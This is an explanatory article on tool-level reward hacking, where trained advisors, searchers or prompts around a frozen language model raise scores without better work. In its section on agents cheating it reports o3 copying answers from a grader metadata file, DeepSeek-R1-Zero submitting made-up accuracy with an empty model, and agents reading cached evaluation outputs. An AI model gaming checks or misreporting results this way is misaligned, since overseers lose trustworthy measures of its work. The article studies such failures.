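# Tool-level reward hacking: when a trained tool raises a frozen agent's score without making it more useful

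## A trainable tool around a frozen agent

Tool-level reward hacking occurs when a component that a developer trained around an AI model raises the system's score without making the system more useful. Developers often leave a language model unchanged and improve something around it, such as a search program that fetches documents, a second model that gives advice, a store of notes from earlier tasks, a prompt, or the code that runs the whole system. They usually guide this work by the model's score on a set of tasks. If the component starts to raise the score in a way that skips the work the score is meant to measure, training will reinforce that behaviour, because the score is the only signal training uses.

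An agent is a language model that carries out a task and may call programs to do so. A frozen agent is one whose weights, the numbers that training sets, stay fixed while something around it changes. "Tool" is used here more broadly than usual to mean any component outside the agent's weights that shapes what the agent sees or does. This includes searchers, advisors and the harness, which is the prompts, tools, memory and control code through which a model works on a task. A scorer turns the agent's output into a number. It can be a rule that compares the answer with a key, a suite of software tests, or another model acting as judge. The score is the average of those numbers over a set of tasks. Utility is how well the agent and its tool perform on the tasks they will meet in use. Metric inflation is a rise in the score without a matching rise in utility.

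The simplest reason to train a tool instead of the model itself is lack of access to the model's weights. Companies sell their strongest models through an interface that takes text and returns text, so customers cannot fine-tune them. A customer who needs a closed model to follow an obscure rulebook or one person's taste can only prompt it, and a fixed prompt cannot adapt to each new input. *How to Train Your Advisor* (Asawa, Zhu et al., 2025) addresses this problem with Advisor Models, a method that trains a small open model to write new advice for each input. The closed model then reads this advice along with the task.

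An advisor with 7 billion parameters is also far cheaper to train than the model it advises, but the training still has to call the larger model many times. Asawa and colleagues calculate that 200 examples, 20 passes over them and 8 attempts per example in each pass require 32,000 calls, which they estimate would cost thousands of dollars with a frontier model. They therefore trained their advisors with cheap models and then used them with other models. An advisor trained to help GPT-4.1 mini with tax returns raised the accuracy of the much stronger GPT-5.2 from 67.2% to 85.6%.

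That move also shows why engineers like separate parts. A developer can retrain the searcher and leave the memory alone, or put a newer model behind the same advisor. The frozen model cannot lose old skills, since nothing in it changes. The system could still get worse at other jobs if the tool gave bad advice there, but Asawa and colleagues tested advisors on benchmarks they weren't trained for and found no loss.

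### One question through the loop

RuleArena Taxes, the benchmark behind those figures, gives a model one person's tax profile and the complete filing instructions, and asks for the tax owed or the refund due. During training, a single question goes through these steps:

1. GPT-4.1 mini, the frozen agent, makes a first attempt.
2. The advisor reads the attempt and writes advice in ordinary language.
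3. GPT-4.1 mini reads the advice and gives a revised answer.
4. The scorer compares the answer with the correct amount and awards 1 or 0.
5. The training algorithm uses that mark to adjust the advisor's weights.

Simpler tasks have no first attempt. On longer tasks, such as repairing software, the advisor gives advice every five steps and receives a single reward at the end for all of it.

The mark attaches to the answer. Nothing in the loop inspects the advice. A sound explanation of a deduction rule and a stray remark that happens to tip GPT-4.1 mini towards the right amount both earn a 1. In symbols, let $x$ be a task from the training tasks $D$, $o$ the agent's final answer with tool $T$ in place, and $R(o)$ the mark. Training searches for the tool that maximizes

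$$J(T) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\,[R(o)].$$

Utility appears nowhere in the expression. It enters only so far as $R$ and $D$ happen to stand in for it.

In this case, the improvement from training carried over to questions the advisor had not seen. On 25 held-out questions, GPT-4.1 mini's accuracy was 64.8% alone, 52.0% with an untrained advisor, and 76.8% with the trained one. The sample is small, with each question worth four percentage points, and the questions came from the same pool of 100 as the training set. The result is therefore better evidence about tax returns of this type than about tax work in general.

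Developers have two main ways to use scores to improve a tool. One is reinforcement learning, which adjusts a small model's weights so that outputs with high rewards become more likely. Asawa and colleagues use an algorithm called GRPO, in which the advisor writes several pieces of advice for the same question and the agent answers once with each. Training then makes advice that scored above the group's average more likely and advice that scored below it less likely. If every attempt gets the same score, the advisor learns nothing from the question. Training on tasks the agent can't solve therefore wastes money, so the team removed such problems from the software tasks, which left 56 of 100.

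The alternative changes no weights. A second model reads transcripts of the agent's attempts and proposes a new version of the prompt or code. An optimization program tries that version on the training tasks, keeps it if the score improves, and repeats the cycle. GEPA, a well-known optimizer, works on prompts, while other systems rewrite the agent's whole harness. On the tax questions, GEPA reached 58.4% with the same number of reward evaluations as the advisor's training, which beat the untrained advisor but not GPT-4.1 mini alone. A person can read a rewritten prompt from start to finish, whereas an advisor's habits are stored in its weights and show only in its advice. This gives prompt rewriting some protection against metric inflation, but both methods select on the same score, so neither accounts for what that score leaves out.

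### Four kinds of adaptation

A survey of agent adaptation, first posted in December 2025 and revised since, sorts methods by which part changes and whose output earns the reward. Each kind has an example in document search.

| Kind | What changes | What earns the reward | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | The agent | The result a tool returns | DeepRetrieval learns to write search queries; its reward depends on how many relevant documents come back |
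| A2 | The agent | The agent's final output | Search-R1 learns when and what to search; its reward depends on the final answer |
| T1 | The tool | The tool's own output, whichever agent uses it | A standard retriever learns to rank relevant documents first |
| T2 | The tool | A frozen agent's final output | s3 learns to search; its reward depends on a frozen model's answers |

Tool-level reward hacking belongs to T2, a category that predates the current advisors and searchers. In 2023, REPLUG trained a retriever to prefer documents that made text more predictable to a frozen model, an indirect signal of the documents' helpfulness. By 2025, the usual reward was the correctness of the final answer.

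The categories overlap a little. An agent trained under A1 can later serve another agent as a T1 tool. A reward can also resemble T2 without quite fitting it. *Hindsight Structured Advice Distillation* (2026) rewarded one advisor for matching a teacher's recommended advice, not for how the agent then did on the task. That reward rose from 0.57 to 0.74 without leading to better answers. The survey is also inconsistent about prompts: one of its formal definitions counts prompt templates as part of the agent, while its discussion of continual learning places prompt changes under T2. Defining the agent by its weights alone avoids this inconsistency and puts prompts and harnesses on the tool side, where the same loop governs them.

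The survey discusses this danger in only one sentence, which warns that under T2 a trained tool's output may "inflate the frozen agent's score on the training distribution without improving genuine utility" and classes this as tool-level reward hacking. It gives no example or figure. Its evaluation checklist marks safety, including reward hacking, as a secondary concern for T2, and its account of a search tool called QAgent even credits scoring by a frozen model with curing reward hacking. It does recommend a counterfactual comparison, in which the same agent runs on the same tasks with and without the trained tool. It also discusses compromised tools that slip instructions into an agent's input, but those require an attacker, whereas tool-level reward hacking can arise when a well-meaning developer trains a tool on an imperfect score.

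Reward hacking is older than language models, and definitions of it differ in strictness. In *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) say it occurs when optimization shifts a model towards outputs that maximize the training reward, $\tilde{r}$, while what the developer wants, $r^*$, gets worse. They trace the idea to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) defines it more loosely, requiring only that a model improve the measured objective by exploiting omissions or artifacts instead of improving the intended outcome. The difference matters for tools because a search tool that adds ten points to the score without changing the quality of the agent's real work counts as reward hacking only under the looser definition. Metric inflation follows that definition, because such a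 tool gives the developer no real benefit.

The survey also ranks the kinds of adaptation by how easily a learner can game the reward. It argues that A1 rewards are harder to game because they rest on deterministic tool output, such as whether the code runs or the document turns up. A2 rewards are easier to game because an agent can pass a check on its final answer in many ways without properly solving the task. The survey doesn't explicitly rank T2, but T2's reward also comes from the final answer, so the reasoning about A2 should apply to it too.

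This ranking rests on argument, since the survey cites no experiment that trains the different kinds on the same tasks and counts the hacks. Execution may also give less protection than the ranking implies. Wang and colleagues point out that people often assume rewards from programmatic checkers are robust when they are only narrow. A checker that marks only the final result can't distinguish a derivation from a lucky guess.

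### When the agent itself cheats

Better evidence on this point comes from agents that cheat on their own tasks. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, Thaman (2026) gave thirteen models from 2024 and 2025 tasks such as searching logs and building data pipelines in a sandbox with a command line and a Python interpreter. A grader outside the sandbox recomputed the expected outputs, which made the grading highly deterministic. Thaman then used separate rules to search each run's logs for exploits.

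One task asked for certain record numbers from a 50-megabyte service log, which takes about eight tool calls to do honestly. OpenAI's o3 finished in two by listing the directory, finding a file of grader metadata that already contained the numbers, and copying them. In another run, DeepSeek-R1-Zero was supposed to train and evaluate a small machine-learning model. It read the script that checked submissions, found that the script never loaded the model, and submitted made-up accuracy figures with an empty model file. Across the benchmark, exploit rates ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero.

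The o3 run complicates the survey's ranking because its answer was correct, and a correct answer passes recomputation no matter where it came from. Execution-based marking seems to protect a task only when the agent can reach neither the answer nor the checker, and Thaman's second experiment fits that reading. Stricter checks, protected grading files and reduced file access, among other changes, cut the average exploit rate from 6.5% to 0.8%, with task success almost unchanged at 82.8% against 83.2%. However, the benchmark tests finished models when a shortcut is available, which is weaker evidence about what models would learn from a reward. DeepSeek-V3, which shares its base model with R1-Zero but had much less reinforcement learning, cheated in only 0.6% of cases. That hints at an effect of training, but *EvalSafetyGap* treats it as only suggestive because the comparison covers a single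 model family.

An agent can also earn its reward with well-formed tool calls and correct final answers while its reasoning does not depend on what the calls return. Ma, Huang and colleagues (2025) call this tool-call hacking in *Proof-of-Use*. They retrained DeepResearcher, an agent for research questions, with a larger set of search tools and a reward for correct format and correct answers. After retraining, it sent 94.6% of its calls to web search and 3.2% to the browser that opens the pages.

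Lopsided use doesn't prove pretence, since web search might have been the best tool available. In a more telling test, the team replaced the text of a tool's response with the single word "content", and the agent carried on as though it had found the information it wanted. Ma and colleagues describe this as typical behaviour but give no rate for it. Their remedy is to reward an agent for naming the evidence it used, and to check whether its verdict on that evidence changes when someone swaps the text. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require several facts, a judging model accepted 67.2% of the resulting agent's answers, compared with 61.7% for the retrained DeepResearcher.

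Ma and colleagues also offer some support for the survey's ranking. They argue that retrieval tools are easier to fake than code or maths tools, because the output shows a wrong calculation but not an unread document. But they left code and maths tools out of their experiments, so this comparison is also untested.

In both studies the agent itself is at fault, and an investigator can look for signs of this in a command log that shows it opened the wrong file, or in reasoning that continues unchanged after the evidence is removed. A trained tool can inflate a score even when the frozen agent does nothing wrong. Suppose the tax advisor had memorized the answers to its 75 training questions and wrote each one into its advice. GPT-4.1 mini would read the advice, trust it and report the amount, without opening any forbidden file. It would even pass the test that DeepResearcher failed, because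 its answer would depend on what the tool gave it. Thaman's exploit rates measure acts by agents, so they don't show how often trained tools do this, and *EvalSafetyGap* rightly warns against pooling different mechanisms of reward hacking into one rate.

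## How a score can rise without better work

The training objective given earlier leaves the frozen agent implicit. Let $T(x)$ be whatever the tool supplies for a task $x$, and $A(x, T(x))$ the answer that the agent $A$ then gives. The objective becomes

$$J_D(T) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\big[R(x, A(x, T(x)))\big],$$

where $D$ is again the set of training tasks and $R$ the mark, from 0 to 1. Jiang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptation of Agentic AI*, the survey that warns of tool-level reward hacking, give the same objective in more general notation for every T2 method. Utility has a similar form:

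$$U(T) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim Q}\big[V(x, A(x, T(x)))\big].$$

$Q$ stands for the tasks people will bring to the finished system, and $V$ for how well an answer does the job, on the same scale as $R$. Both formulas use the same agent, but they differ in the tasks and the measure of quality.

Training fits the tool to both the agent and the scorer, so the tool can raise the score by exploiting a flaw in either one. Some agents might copy any figure that a tool presents as certain, and some scorers accept any answer that contains the right name. Such flaws can go unnoticed when the agent works without the tool. For example, if the agent rarely lists ten names in an answer, a lenient scorer has few chances to make a mistake until a tool makes such lists common.

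Fitting a tool to the agent's habits can also be useful. Jiang and colleagues cite BGM, a system that trains a "bridge model" to turn search results into a form the frozen model finds useful. The bridge model raised accuracy on questions by a relative 38%. The objective doesn't distinguish a gain like this from a higher score without better work.

Supervised training, like reinforcement learning, can raise the agent's score without making the tool more useful. Jiang and colleagues describe a form of supervised training in which the tool imitates its own past outputs, each weighted by the quality of the answer that followed. If right answers get a weight of 1 and wrong ones get 0, the tool learns to repeat whatever it did before the agent got a question right, including anything that didn't affect the answer.

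### Three gaps between score and utility

A tool's contribution is its gain over the agent alone. If $\varnothing$ denotes no tool, the gain in score is $\Delta J_D(T) = J_D(T) - J_D(\varnothing)$ and the gain in utility is $\Delta U(T) = U(T) - U(\varnothing)$. A tool inflates the metric when $\Delta J_D(T)$ is positive and larger than $\Delta U(T)$. If the developer obtained the tool by optimizing $J_D$, this inflation is tool-level reward hacking. Reward hacking varies in degree, and a tool that adds ten points to the score and nine to utility is still a good tool with a slightly inflated score.

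The difference between the two gains splits exactly into three parts. Let $P$ be the source from which the developer drew the training tasks, and let $J_P$ and $J_Q$ be the average marks, from the same scorer, on new tasks from that source and on the tasks met in use. Then

$$\Delta J_D - \Delta U = \underbrace{(\Delta J_D - \Delta J_P)}_{\text{fitting gap}} + \underbrace{(\Delta J_P - \Delta J_Q)}_{\text{shift gap}} + \underbrace{(\Delta J_Q - \Delta U)}_{\text{scorer gap}}.$$

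The equation holds for any tool because the $\Delta J_P$ and $\Delta J_Q$ terms cancel. The fitting gap is the part of the gain that disappears on new tasks of the same kind. The shift gap is the part that disappears when the tool moves from those tasks to the ones people bring. The scorer gap is the remaining gain in score on real tasks minus the actual improvement in the work. The held-out questions in the tax experiment came from the training pool, so they tell us only about the fitting gap.

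Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) did this kind of accounting for image classifiers in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*. They built new test sets for two benchmarks, following the original procedures closely, and accuracy fell by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 on ImageNet. They split the fall into an adaptivity gap (years of tuning on the old test images), a distribution gap (a difference between the old and new images as a whole) and a generalization gap (chance in drawing the new sample). The new test sets were large enough to rule out chance. The other two gaps are hard to tell apart for any single model, so the team compared many models. Each point gained on the old ImageNet test went with a gain of 1.1 points on the new one, and for CIFAR-10 the gain was 1.7 points. Later models should have gained less on the new images than on the old ones if tuning had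 inflated the old scores, so Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were slightly harder.

A lower raw score on new tasks is weak evidence against a tool. If the new tasks are harder, the agent will also score lower without the tool, and the tool's gain, the difference between the two scores, may be unchanged. Comparing gains instead of raw scores removes the effect of difficulty when it lowers both scores equally. Difficulty can still affect the gain, because a tool may help more on easy tasks than on hard ones.

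The gaps can also cancel. A scorer that checks only the final number would miss an improvement in the agent's explanations, which makes the scorer gap negative and could hide a fitting gap of the same size. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) uses a quantity that matches the scorer gap. It is the amount by which the score overstates true performance after optimization, minus the amount before. Wahi advises also reporting the score and the independent measure separately, and notes that subtracting one from the other is meaningful only if both use the same scale.

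### An invented example

Suppose an agent answers short factual questions and gets 50 out of 100 right. The scorer gives a mark if the correct name or date appears anywhere in the answer. A strict marker accepts only a single, committed answer, which is what users want. A developer trains three tools and tests each on new questions like the ones users ask, so the shift gap is zero. All the numbers are made up.

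| Tool | Training tasks | New tasks, same scorer | New tasks, strict marking |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Evidence finder | 60 | 59 | 59 |
| Answer-pattern tool | 70 | 50 | 50 |
| Many-answers tool | 68 | 67 | 48 |

The evidence finder looks up relevant documents. Its training score rises by 10 points and its utility by 9, which leaves a fitting gap of 1.

The answer-pattern tool relies on an accidental pattern in the training set. When a training question compares two people, the answer is nearly always the older one, so the tool gives the agent a hint to prefer the older person. In new questions, the older person is the right answer only half the time. The hint then corrects as many answers as it makes wrong, so the whole 20-point gain is a fitting gap.

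The many-answers tool tells the agent to mention every plausible candidate. This raises the score on new questions too, because the scorer is equally lenient on them. Under strict marking, the agent does slightly worse than it did without the tool, because it now hedges on a few questions it used to answer outright. The inflation is again 20 points (score rises by 18 and utility falls by 2), but the scorer gap accounts for 19 of them.

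Testing on new questions reveals the answer-pattern tool's flaw, but the many-answers tool still scores very well. Strictly marking the old training questions would remove the many-answers tool's advantage, while the answer-pattern tool would keep its 70 because those answers are correct. Wahi points out more generally that new inputs and new evaluators provide different kinds of independence, and that a careful test should state which kind it has.

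A developer who picks the highest-scoring tool would choose the answer-pattern tool based on training scores, the many-answers tool based on held-out scores, and the evidence finder only under strict marking. Adding held-out tasks could therefore lead the developer to switch from a tool that does nothing to a harmful one.

Where a trick shows up also depends on how the developer chooses the new tasks. If one person wrote the whole benchmark and favoured older people throughout, the answer-pattern tool would also score 70 on held-out questions from that benchmark. Its score would fall only on questions from elsewhere, so the trick would count as a shift gap.

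On a real test of 100 questions, a score near 50 has a standard error of about five points, so the difference between 60 and 59 would mean nothing, and even the evidence finder's advantage would need a larger test to confirm it. Strict marking is another scoring method with its own errors. Wahi asks researchers to say what their independent evaluation measures instead of treating it as the truth.

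### When the agent changes

The split assumes that the agent stays the same. Developers often replace models, so a separate question is whether the gain survives when another agent $A'$ replaces $A$. Jiang and colleagues say that systematic tests of this are rare. Their example is s3, a trained searcher that improved answers with both Qwen2.5-14B and Claude as the frozen model. Another example is the tax advisor that went from GPT-4.1 mini to GPT-5.2.

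Whether a tool's gain transfers to other agents is largely independent of whether the gain is real. The answer-pattern hint would raise the training score of any agent that followed it, and a tool that states memorized answers might transfer best of all, since copying takes little skill. Conversely, a bridge model that suits one agent's way of reading could be useless to a different agent and still benefit its original users. Failure to transfer shows that the gain depends on the agent, which matters for planning an upgrade, but it does not show that the gain was false.

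### Does overfitting count as reward hacking?

The answer-pattern tool earned every point on the training tasks with a correct answer and exploited no flaw in the scorer. Many people would simply say that it overfitted. But Jiang and colleagues' warning covers this case, because the warning concerns scores on the training distribution. Wang and colleagues also list benchmark overfitting as a form of reward hacking, and *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints* (2026) illustrates reward hacking with runs in which training accuracy climbs while test accuracy stagnates. That paper lists small answer spaces, such as those of true-or-false questions, as one source of loopholes.

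Other writers define reward hacking more narrowly. Thaman reserves the term for exploits aimed at a reward or measurement mechanism. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) distinguishes flawed scores from environments with too few constraints, where an agent can bypass the challenge through a bug, but acknowledges that the boundary is fuzzy because the score and the environment together define the task. Failures under new conditions have their own literature, on goal misgeneralization, which covers deployed agents that pursue goals at odds with the ones their training encoded. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) treats that work separately from reward hacking, whereas Wang and colleagues consider the two concepts closely related. Each of the three gaps therefore roughly corresponds to an existing research field.

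The narrow usage has a practical advantage, because using one label for both tools makes it easier to choose the wrong fix. More varied training questions would fix only the answer-pattern tool, and a better scorer would fix only the many-answers tool.

But the boundary is hard to draw when the learner is a tool. The imagined tax advisor that memorized its 75 training answers overfits, because it is useless on any new question. It also turns a test of reasoning into a test of copying, which most people would call a hack. The broad usage avoids arguments about such cases, and it does little harm as long as whoever reports inflation also says which gap it falls in.

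### The older theory of proxy rewards

Most of the theory comes from reinforcement learning and concerns the scorer gap. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked when optimizing a proxy, an imperfect stand-in for the true reward, could make behaviour worse. A policy is a rule for choosing actions. Skalse and colleagues call a proxy and a true reward hackable, relative to a set of policies, if the set contains two policies that they rank in opposite order:

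$$J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi) < J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_{\text{true}}(\pi) > J_{\text{true}}(\pi').$$

In their example, a robot can clean any of three rooms, an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. A proxy that rewards only the attic and bedroom is incomplete but safe, because no choice of rooms scores higher than another on the proxy while being worth less to the owner. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic alone above cleaning the other two rooms, which together are worth twice as much to the owner.

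Their main theorem covers sets that include every policy that acts with some randomness. For such a set, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards treats every policy alike. This is because expected reward is a linear function of how often a policy takes each action in each state, so it rises fastest in a fixed direction for each reward function. If the two directions differ, some small change in behaviour raises one reward and lowers the other. But for a finite set of policies, an imperfect but unhackable proxy always exists.

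A tool around a frozen agent doesn't fit neatly into either case. The relevant policies are the behaviours that the tool's outputs can draw from that agent, which may be a small part of all possible behaviour. The main theorem requires a set with some volume, and Skalse and colleagues give examples of infinite sets without volume, some of which allow a safe imperfect proxy and some of which don't. A developer who compares twelve prompts has a finite set. The theorem for finite sets guarantees that some safe imperfect proxy exists for those prompts, but it does not guarantee that the developer's scorer is one.

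Skalse and colleagues also stress that a hackable proxy need not lead to hacking, because training may never reach the bad policy. Their definition, like the stricter one from Wang and colleagues, requires true performance to fall. The many-answers tool meets this requirement (48 against 50), but the answer-pattern tool does not, because it leaves utility unchanged. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) compares the optimized policy with a base policy and defines hacking as the case where the optimized policy has lower true reward. For a trained tool, the natural base is the agent alone, so this definition is close to a counterfactual comparison. It would not classify the answer-pattern tool as hacking either, though that tool still counts as metric inflation.

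Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how the damage grows. Human judgments were too expensive to collect in bulk, so a reward model with 6 billion parameters played the human and supplied the "gold" score. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the team trained smaller reward models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, to imitate it. They then optimized GPT-3 models against these imitations. One method was reinforcement learning. The other was best-of-$n$ sampling, in which the model writes $n$ answers and the proxy picks its favourite. The proxy score kept rising while the gold score rose and then fell. For best-of-$n$, the gold score followed

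$$R(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d),$$

where $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence, a measure of how far the distribution of answers has moved from the original model's. The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the proxy. The gold score peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and is back where it started at twice that distance. The team chose this formula using values of $n$ up to about 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to 60,000.

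Larger reward models and more data delayed the damage. A penalty on KL divergence, a common safeguard, didn't improve the gold score at a given divergence and had much the same effect as stopping early. Gao and colleagues also found that reinforcement learning takes far more divergence than best-of-$n$ to reach a similar result, so KL divergence can't be used to compare how hard two methods have optimized.

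Gao and colleagues explain their results with four versions of Goodhart's law. In the regressional version, the proxy is the gold score plus independent noise, so optimization partly selects answers with lucky noise. If the gold score and the noise are normally distributed with equal variance, half of the apparent gain is real. This noise makes the proxy overstate the gain but does not make the gold score fall. The fall comes mainly from the extremal version, in which optimization produces unusual answers for which the proxy no longer tracks quality. The many-answers tool has this effect, because an answer containing the right name was usually right until the tool made long lists normal. In the causal version, the proxy rewards something that merely accompanies quality, such as length. In the adversarial version, a model deliberately manipulates the proxy. Gao and colleagues thought their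 models were too weak to do this, but warned that their curves might not hold for stronger ones.

They also describe overfitting as a special case of Goodhart's law, with the score on a finite sample as the proxy. On this view, the fitting gap and the scorer gap are both examples of Goodhart's law, although their experiments measured only the gap between the proxy and gold scores.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, also accounted for the amount of data. In their model, the largest achievable gain in true reward grows roughly as $\sqrt{\min\{\log M, K\}}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons used to train the proxy and $K$ is the permitted KL divergence. Once $K$ passes about $\log M$, further optimization can't increase true reward and may reduce it. They varied $M$ from 600 to 300,000, using a 70-billion-parameter model as the gold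 standard, and the results fitted the predicted dependence on data well. This suggests caution for tools trained on a few dozen tasks, but only by analogy, because the paper's data were comparisons between answers and most tool training uses a score for each task.

### From weights and prompts to tools

Wahi compares three ways to optimize against a score: changing a model's weights, selecting among its outputs, and rewriting a persistent prompt. The paper offers propositions, a small worked calculation and cases from earlier research, but no new experiments on language models. One case shows a scorer gap in a real system. Rewriting a prompt, which anyone could read, introduced vocabulary that a judging model rewarded. The pass rate for the agent's stated reasons rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the precision with which it identified defects did not change.

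Wahi also gives a limit on how much a small change in behaviour can inflate a score. Let $d$ now be the average KL divergence itself, and let $w$ be the width of the range of the scorer's errors. Optimization can increase the overstatement by at most $w\sqrt{d/2}$. With marks between 0 and 1, $w$ is at most 2, so a divergence of 0.02 allows an increase of up to 0.2, or 20 points out of 100. The limit applies whether the optimization uses weights, selection or prompts, provided that someone limits the change in behaviour itself. Capping the number of edits to a prompt isn't enough, because one line can change every answer.

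The limit is much less helpful for tools that bring in information. A search tool is meant to let the agent give answers it could not give alone. Suppose that on one task in ten, it leads the agent to an answer the agent would otherwise produce once in a million tries. The average divergence is then about 1.4, and the formula allows up to 166 points of inflation on a 100-point scale. A tight limit on divergence would rule out this tool even if every new answer were correct.

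How far a policy moves from the original is a poor predictor of how much its score overstates its quality. Wahi constructs two sets of policies in which the set that stays closer to the original contains the larger overstatement, because it moves towards the scorer's mistake while the other moves away. In a calculation with five possible outputs, restricting the method also gave unreliable protection. When the scorer overrated rare, bad outputs, a limited family of changes standing in for prompts ended with a true reward of 0.603, while best-of-$n$ selection eventually fell to about 0.1. When the scorer overrated an output that was already common, the limited family's true reward fell from 0.309 to 0.042. A prompt or a short piece of advice is therefore no safer than retraining if the agent already takes the shortcut fairly often.

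Wahi acknowledges that the framework holds the environment fixed and does not fully analyse new tools, changed retrieval or new permissions. Wahi's earlier paper, *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), reports a case where this limitation matters. Agents with access to files found cached evaluation outputs and scored 47 out of 47 on a set of contract-analysis tasks. Without the files or the tools to read them, the same skill scored 68.1%. The cause was access to the answers, which would be missed if the case were described as a small change in the agent's policy. Of the three gaps, this is a shift gap, because real contracts don't come with cached answers.

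A simpler result of Wahi's also applies to tools. If one set of policies contains another, its worst possible overstatement is at least as large. A searcher that may write its own summaries can do everything that a searcher limited to returning passages can do, and more, so its worst case is at least as bad. Training may not find that worst case, and the larger set may also contain better tools.

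## Search tools rewarded by a frozen model's answers

s3 is a searcher of the limited kind, able to return passages but not to write its own summaries. Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *s3*, trained a Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion parameters to look things up for a frozen model, the generator, which writes the answer. Pengcheng Jiang, who led this work, later led the survey that warns of tool-level reward hacking.

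### How s3 searches and earns its reward

For each question, the system goes through these steps:

1. The search engine looks up the question in Wikipedia exactly as the user typed it, and the searcher keeps the useful documents.
2. If these aren't enough, the searcher writes a new query.
3. The search engine returns eight documents, and the searcher selects up to three by number.
4. The searcher either declares the search complete or starts another round, with a limit of three rounds and nine documents.
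5. The generator reads the question and the selected documents, and answers.

To answer one test question, the searcher had to find when someone made a film about the inventor of a solar house built from earth-packed tyres. Its first search found the architect, Michael Reynolds, but no film. It then searched for a film about the inventor of the Earthship, found *Garbage Warrior* (2007) and stopped.

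The comparison point is ordinary retrieval, also called naive RAG (retrieval-augmented generation), which gives the generator the top three results for the original question. Let $G$ be the generator, $q$ the question, $a$ the correct answer, and $D_{\text{s3}}$ and $D_{\text{RAG}}$ the two sets of documents. The reward, called Gain Beyond RAG, is

$$\text{GBR}(q) = \text{Acc}(G(q, D_{\text{s3}}), a) - \text{Acc}(G(q, D_{\text{RAG}}), a),$$

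where Acc is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. On paper, the searcher gains a point for rescuing a question that ordinary retrieval gets wrong and loses a point for spoiling one that it gets right.

In training, the searcher can never lose that point, because the team kept only the questions on which ordinary retrieval had failed. They did this to focus training on cases that needed better search. The second term is therefore always zero, and the reward is plain accuracy on hard questions. The subtraction would not change the best strategy on a wider set of questions either, because each question's baseline is fixed before the searcher acts. Practice on questions that ordinary retrieval already answers would discourage harm, but the filter removes those questions. A searcher that tends to throw out a good document from the first batch could do most of its damage on them.

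The filter does block one shortcut, copying the original query. In *SAGE* (2025), models learning to rewrite search queries settled on this because modern search engines already handle the original query well, so copying it earned high rewards. The researchers had to add a penalty for exact copies. In s3, repeating the question retrieves documents with which the generator has already failed.

The team measured accuracy with a metric they built, called generation accuracy. It first strips out capitalization, punctuation and articles, then looks for the correct answer as a run of words in the generator's reply. If that fails, a language model judges whether the reply contains a correct answer. The judge therefore can't correct a reply that the text match passed by mistake. Jiang, Xu and colleagues give the example that "That statement is not true" passes when the correct answer is "true". The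 searcher could have been rewarded for wrong answers that happened to contain the right word, so they removed all yes/no and true/false questions from the training set.

The filtering left 70,286 of 169,615 questions. Training ran for 20 steps of 120 questions, or about 2,400 examples, compared with 170,000 for Search-R1, in which a single model learns both to search and to answer. That comparison slightly overstates s3's efficiency, since the team had to run the generator on the whole pool to find the hard ones. Still, a searcher has little time to learn a scorer's quirks in such a short run. When the team extended one configuration to 300 steps, results improved on most test sets, though the team measured them with the same scorer it used in training.

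### Results under two scorers

The team tested s3 on six sets of general questions with three frozen generators, only one of which, Qwen2.5-14B, had supplied the training reward. Each cell below gives average generation accuracy followed by exact match, both in per cent. Exact match counts a reply as correct only if the whole reply equals the correct answer.

| Frozen generator | No documents | Ordinary retrieval | Search-R1's documents | s3 |
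|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 31.3 / 10.6 | 48.5 / 13.9 | 54.0 / 17.3 | 56.1 / 17.7 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 34.5 / 12.8 | 50.6 / 23.0 | 56.4 / 24.4 | 57.6 / 24.3 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 38.9 / 29.0 | 51.1 / 10.4 | 57.8 / 9.8 | 58.9 / 10.2 |

s3 had higher generation accuracy than ordinary retrieval on all six test sets with every generator. The test sets include questions that ordinary retrieval gets right, so s3 must have corrected more answers than it spoiled, but the number it spoiled can't be determined from the averages. Part of the gain may come from s3 passing on more documents, up to nine compared with three for ordinary retrieval. IRCoT, an untrained method that alternates reasoning with searching and uses up to 12 documents, reached 54.0 with Claude 3 Haiku when a 7-billion-parameter model did the searching. s3's lead over IRCoT is 4.9 points, compared with 7.8 over ordinary retrieval.

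The two scores diverge most for Claude 3 Haiku. s3 raised its generation accuracy from 51.1 to 58.9, while exact match slipped from 10.4 to 10.2. Exact match is the stricter measure, but it gives no credit for a correct answer with extra words, such as "The 44th President of the United States was Barack Obama" when the expected answer is "Barack Obama". Claude 3 Haiku scored 29.0 on exact match without documents, and the lower scores with Wikipedia documents probably reflect longer replies rather than lost knowledge. Asking it to reason step by step, again without documents, also lowered exact match to 10.0 while raising generation accuracy to 50.3.

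Search-R1's results also suggest that exact match largely measures the form of an answer. Search-R1 was trained on exact match, and its own answers scored 43.6 on that metric. When the frozen Qwen2.5-7B answered from the documents Search-R1 had found, exact match was only 17.3, but generation accuracy was slightly higher (54.0, against 52.7 for Search-R1's own answers).

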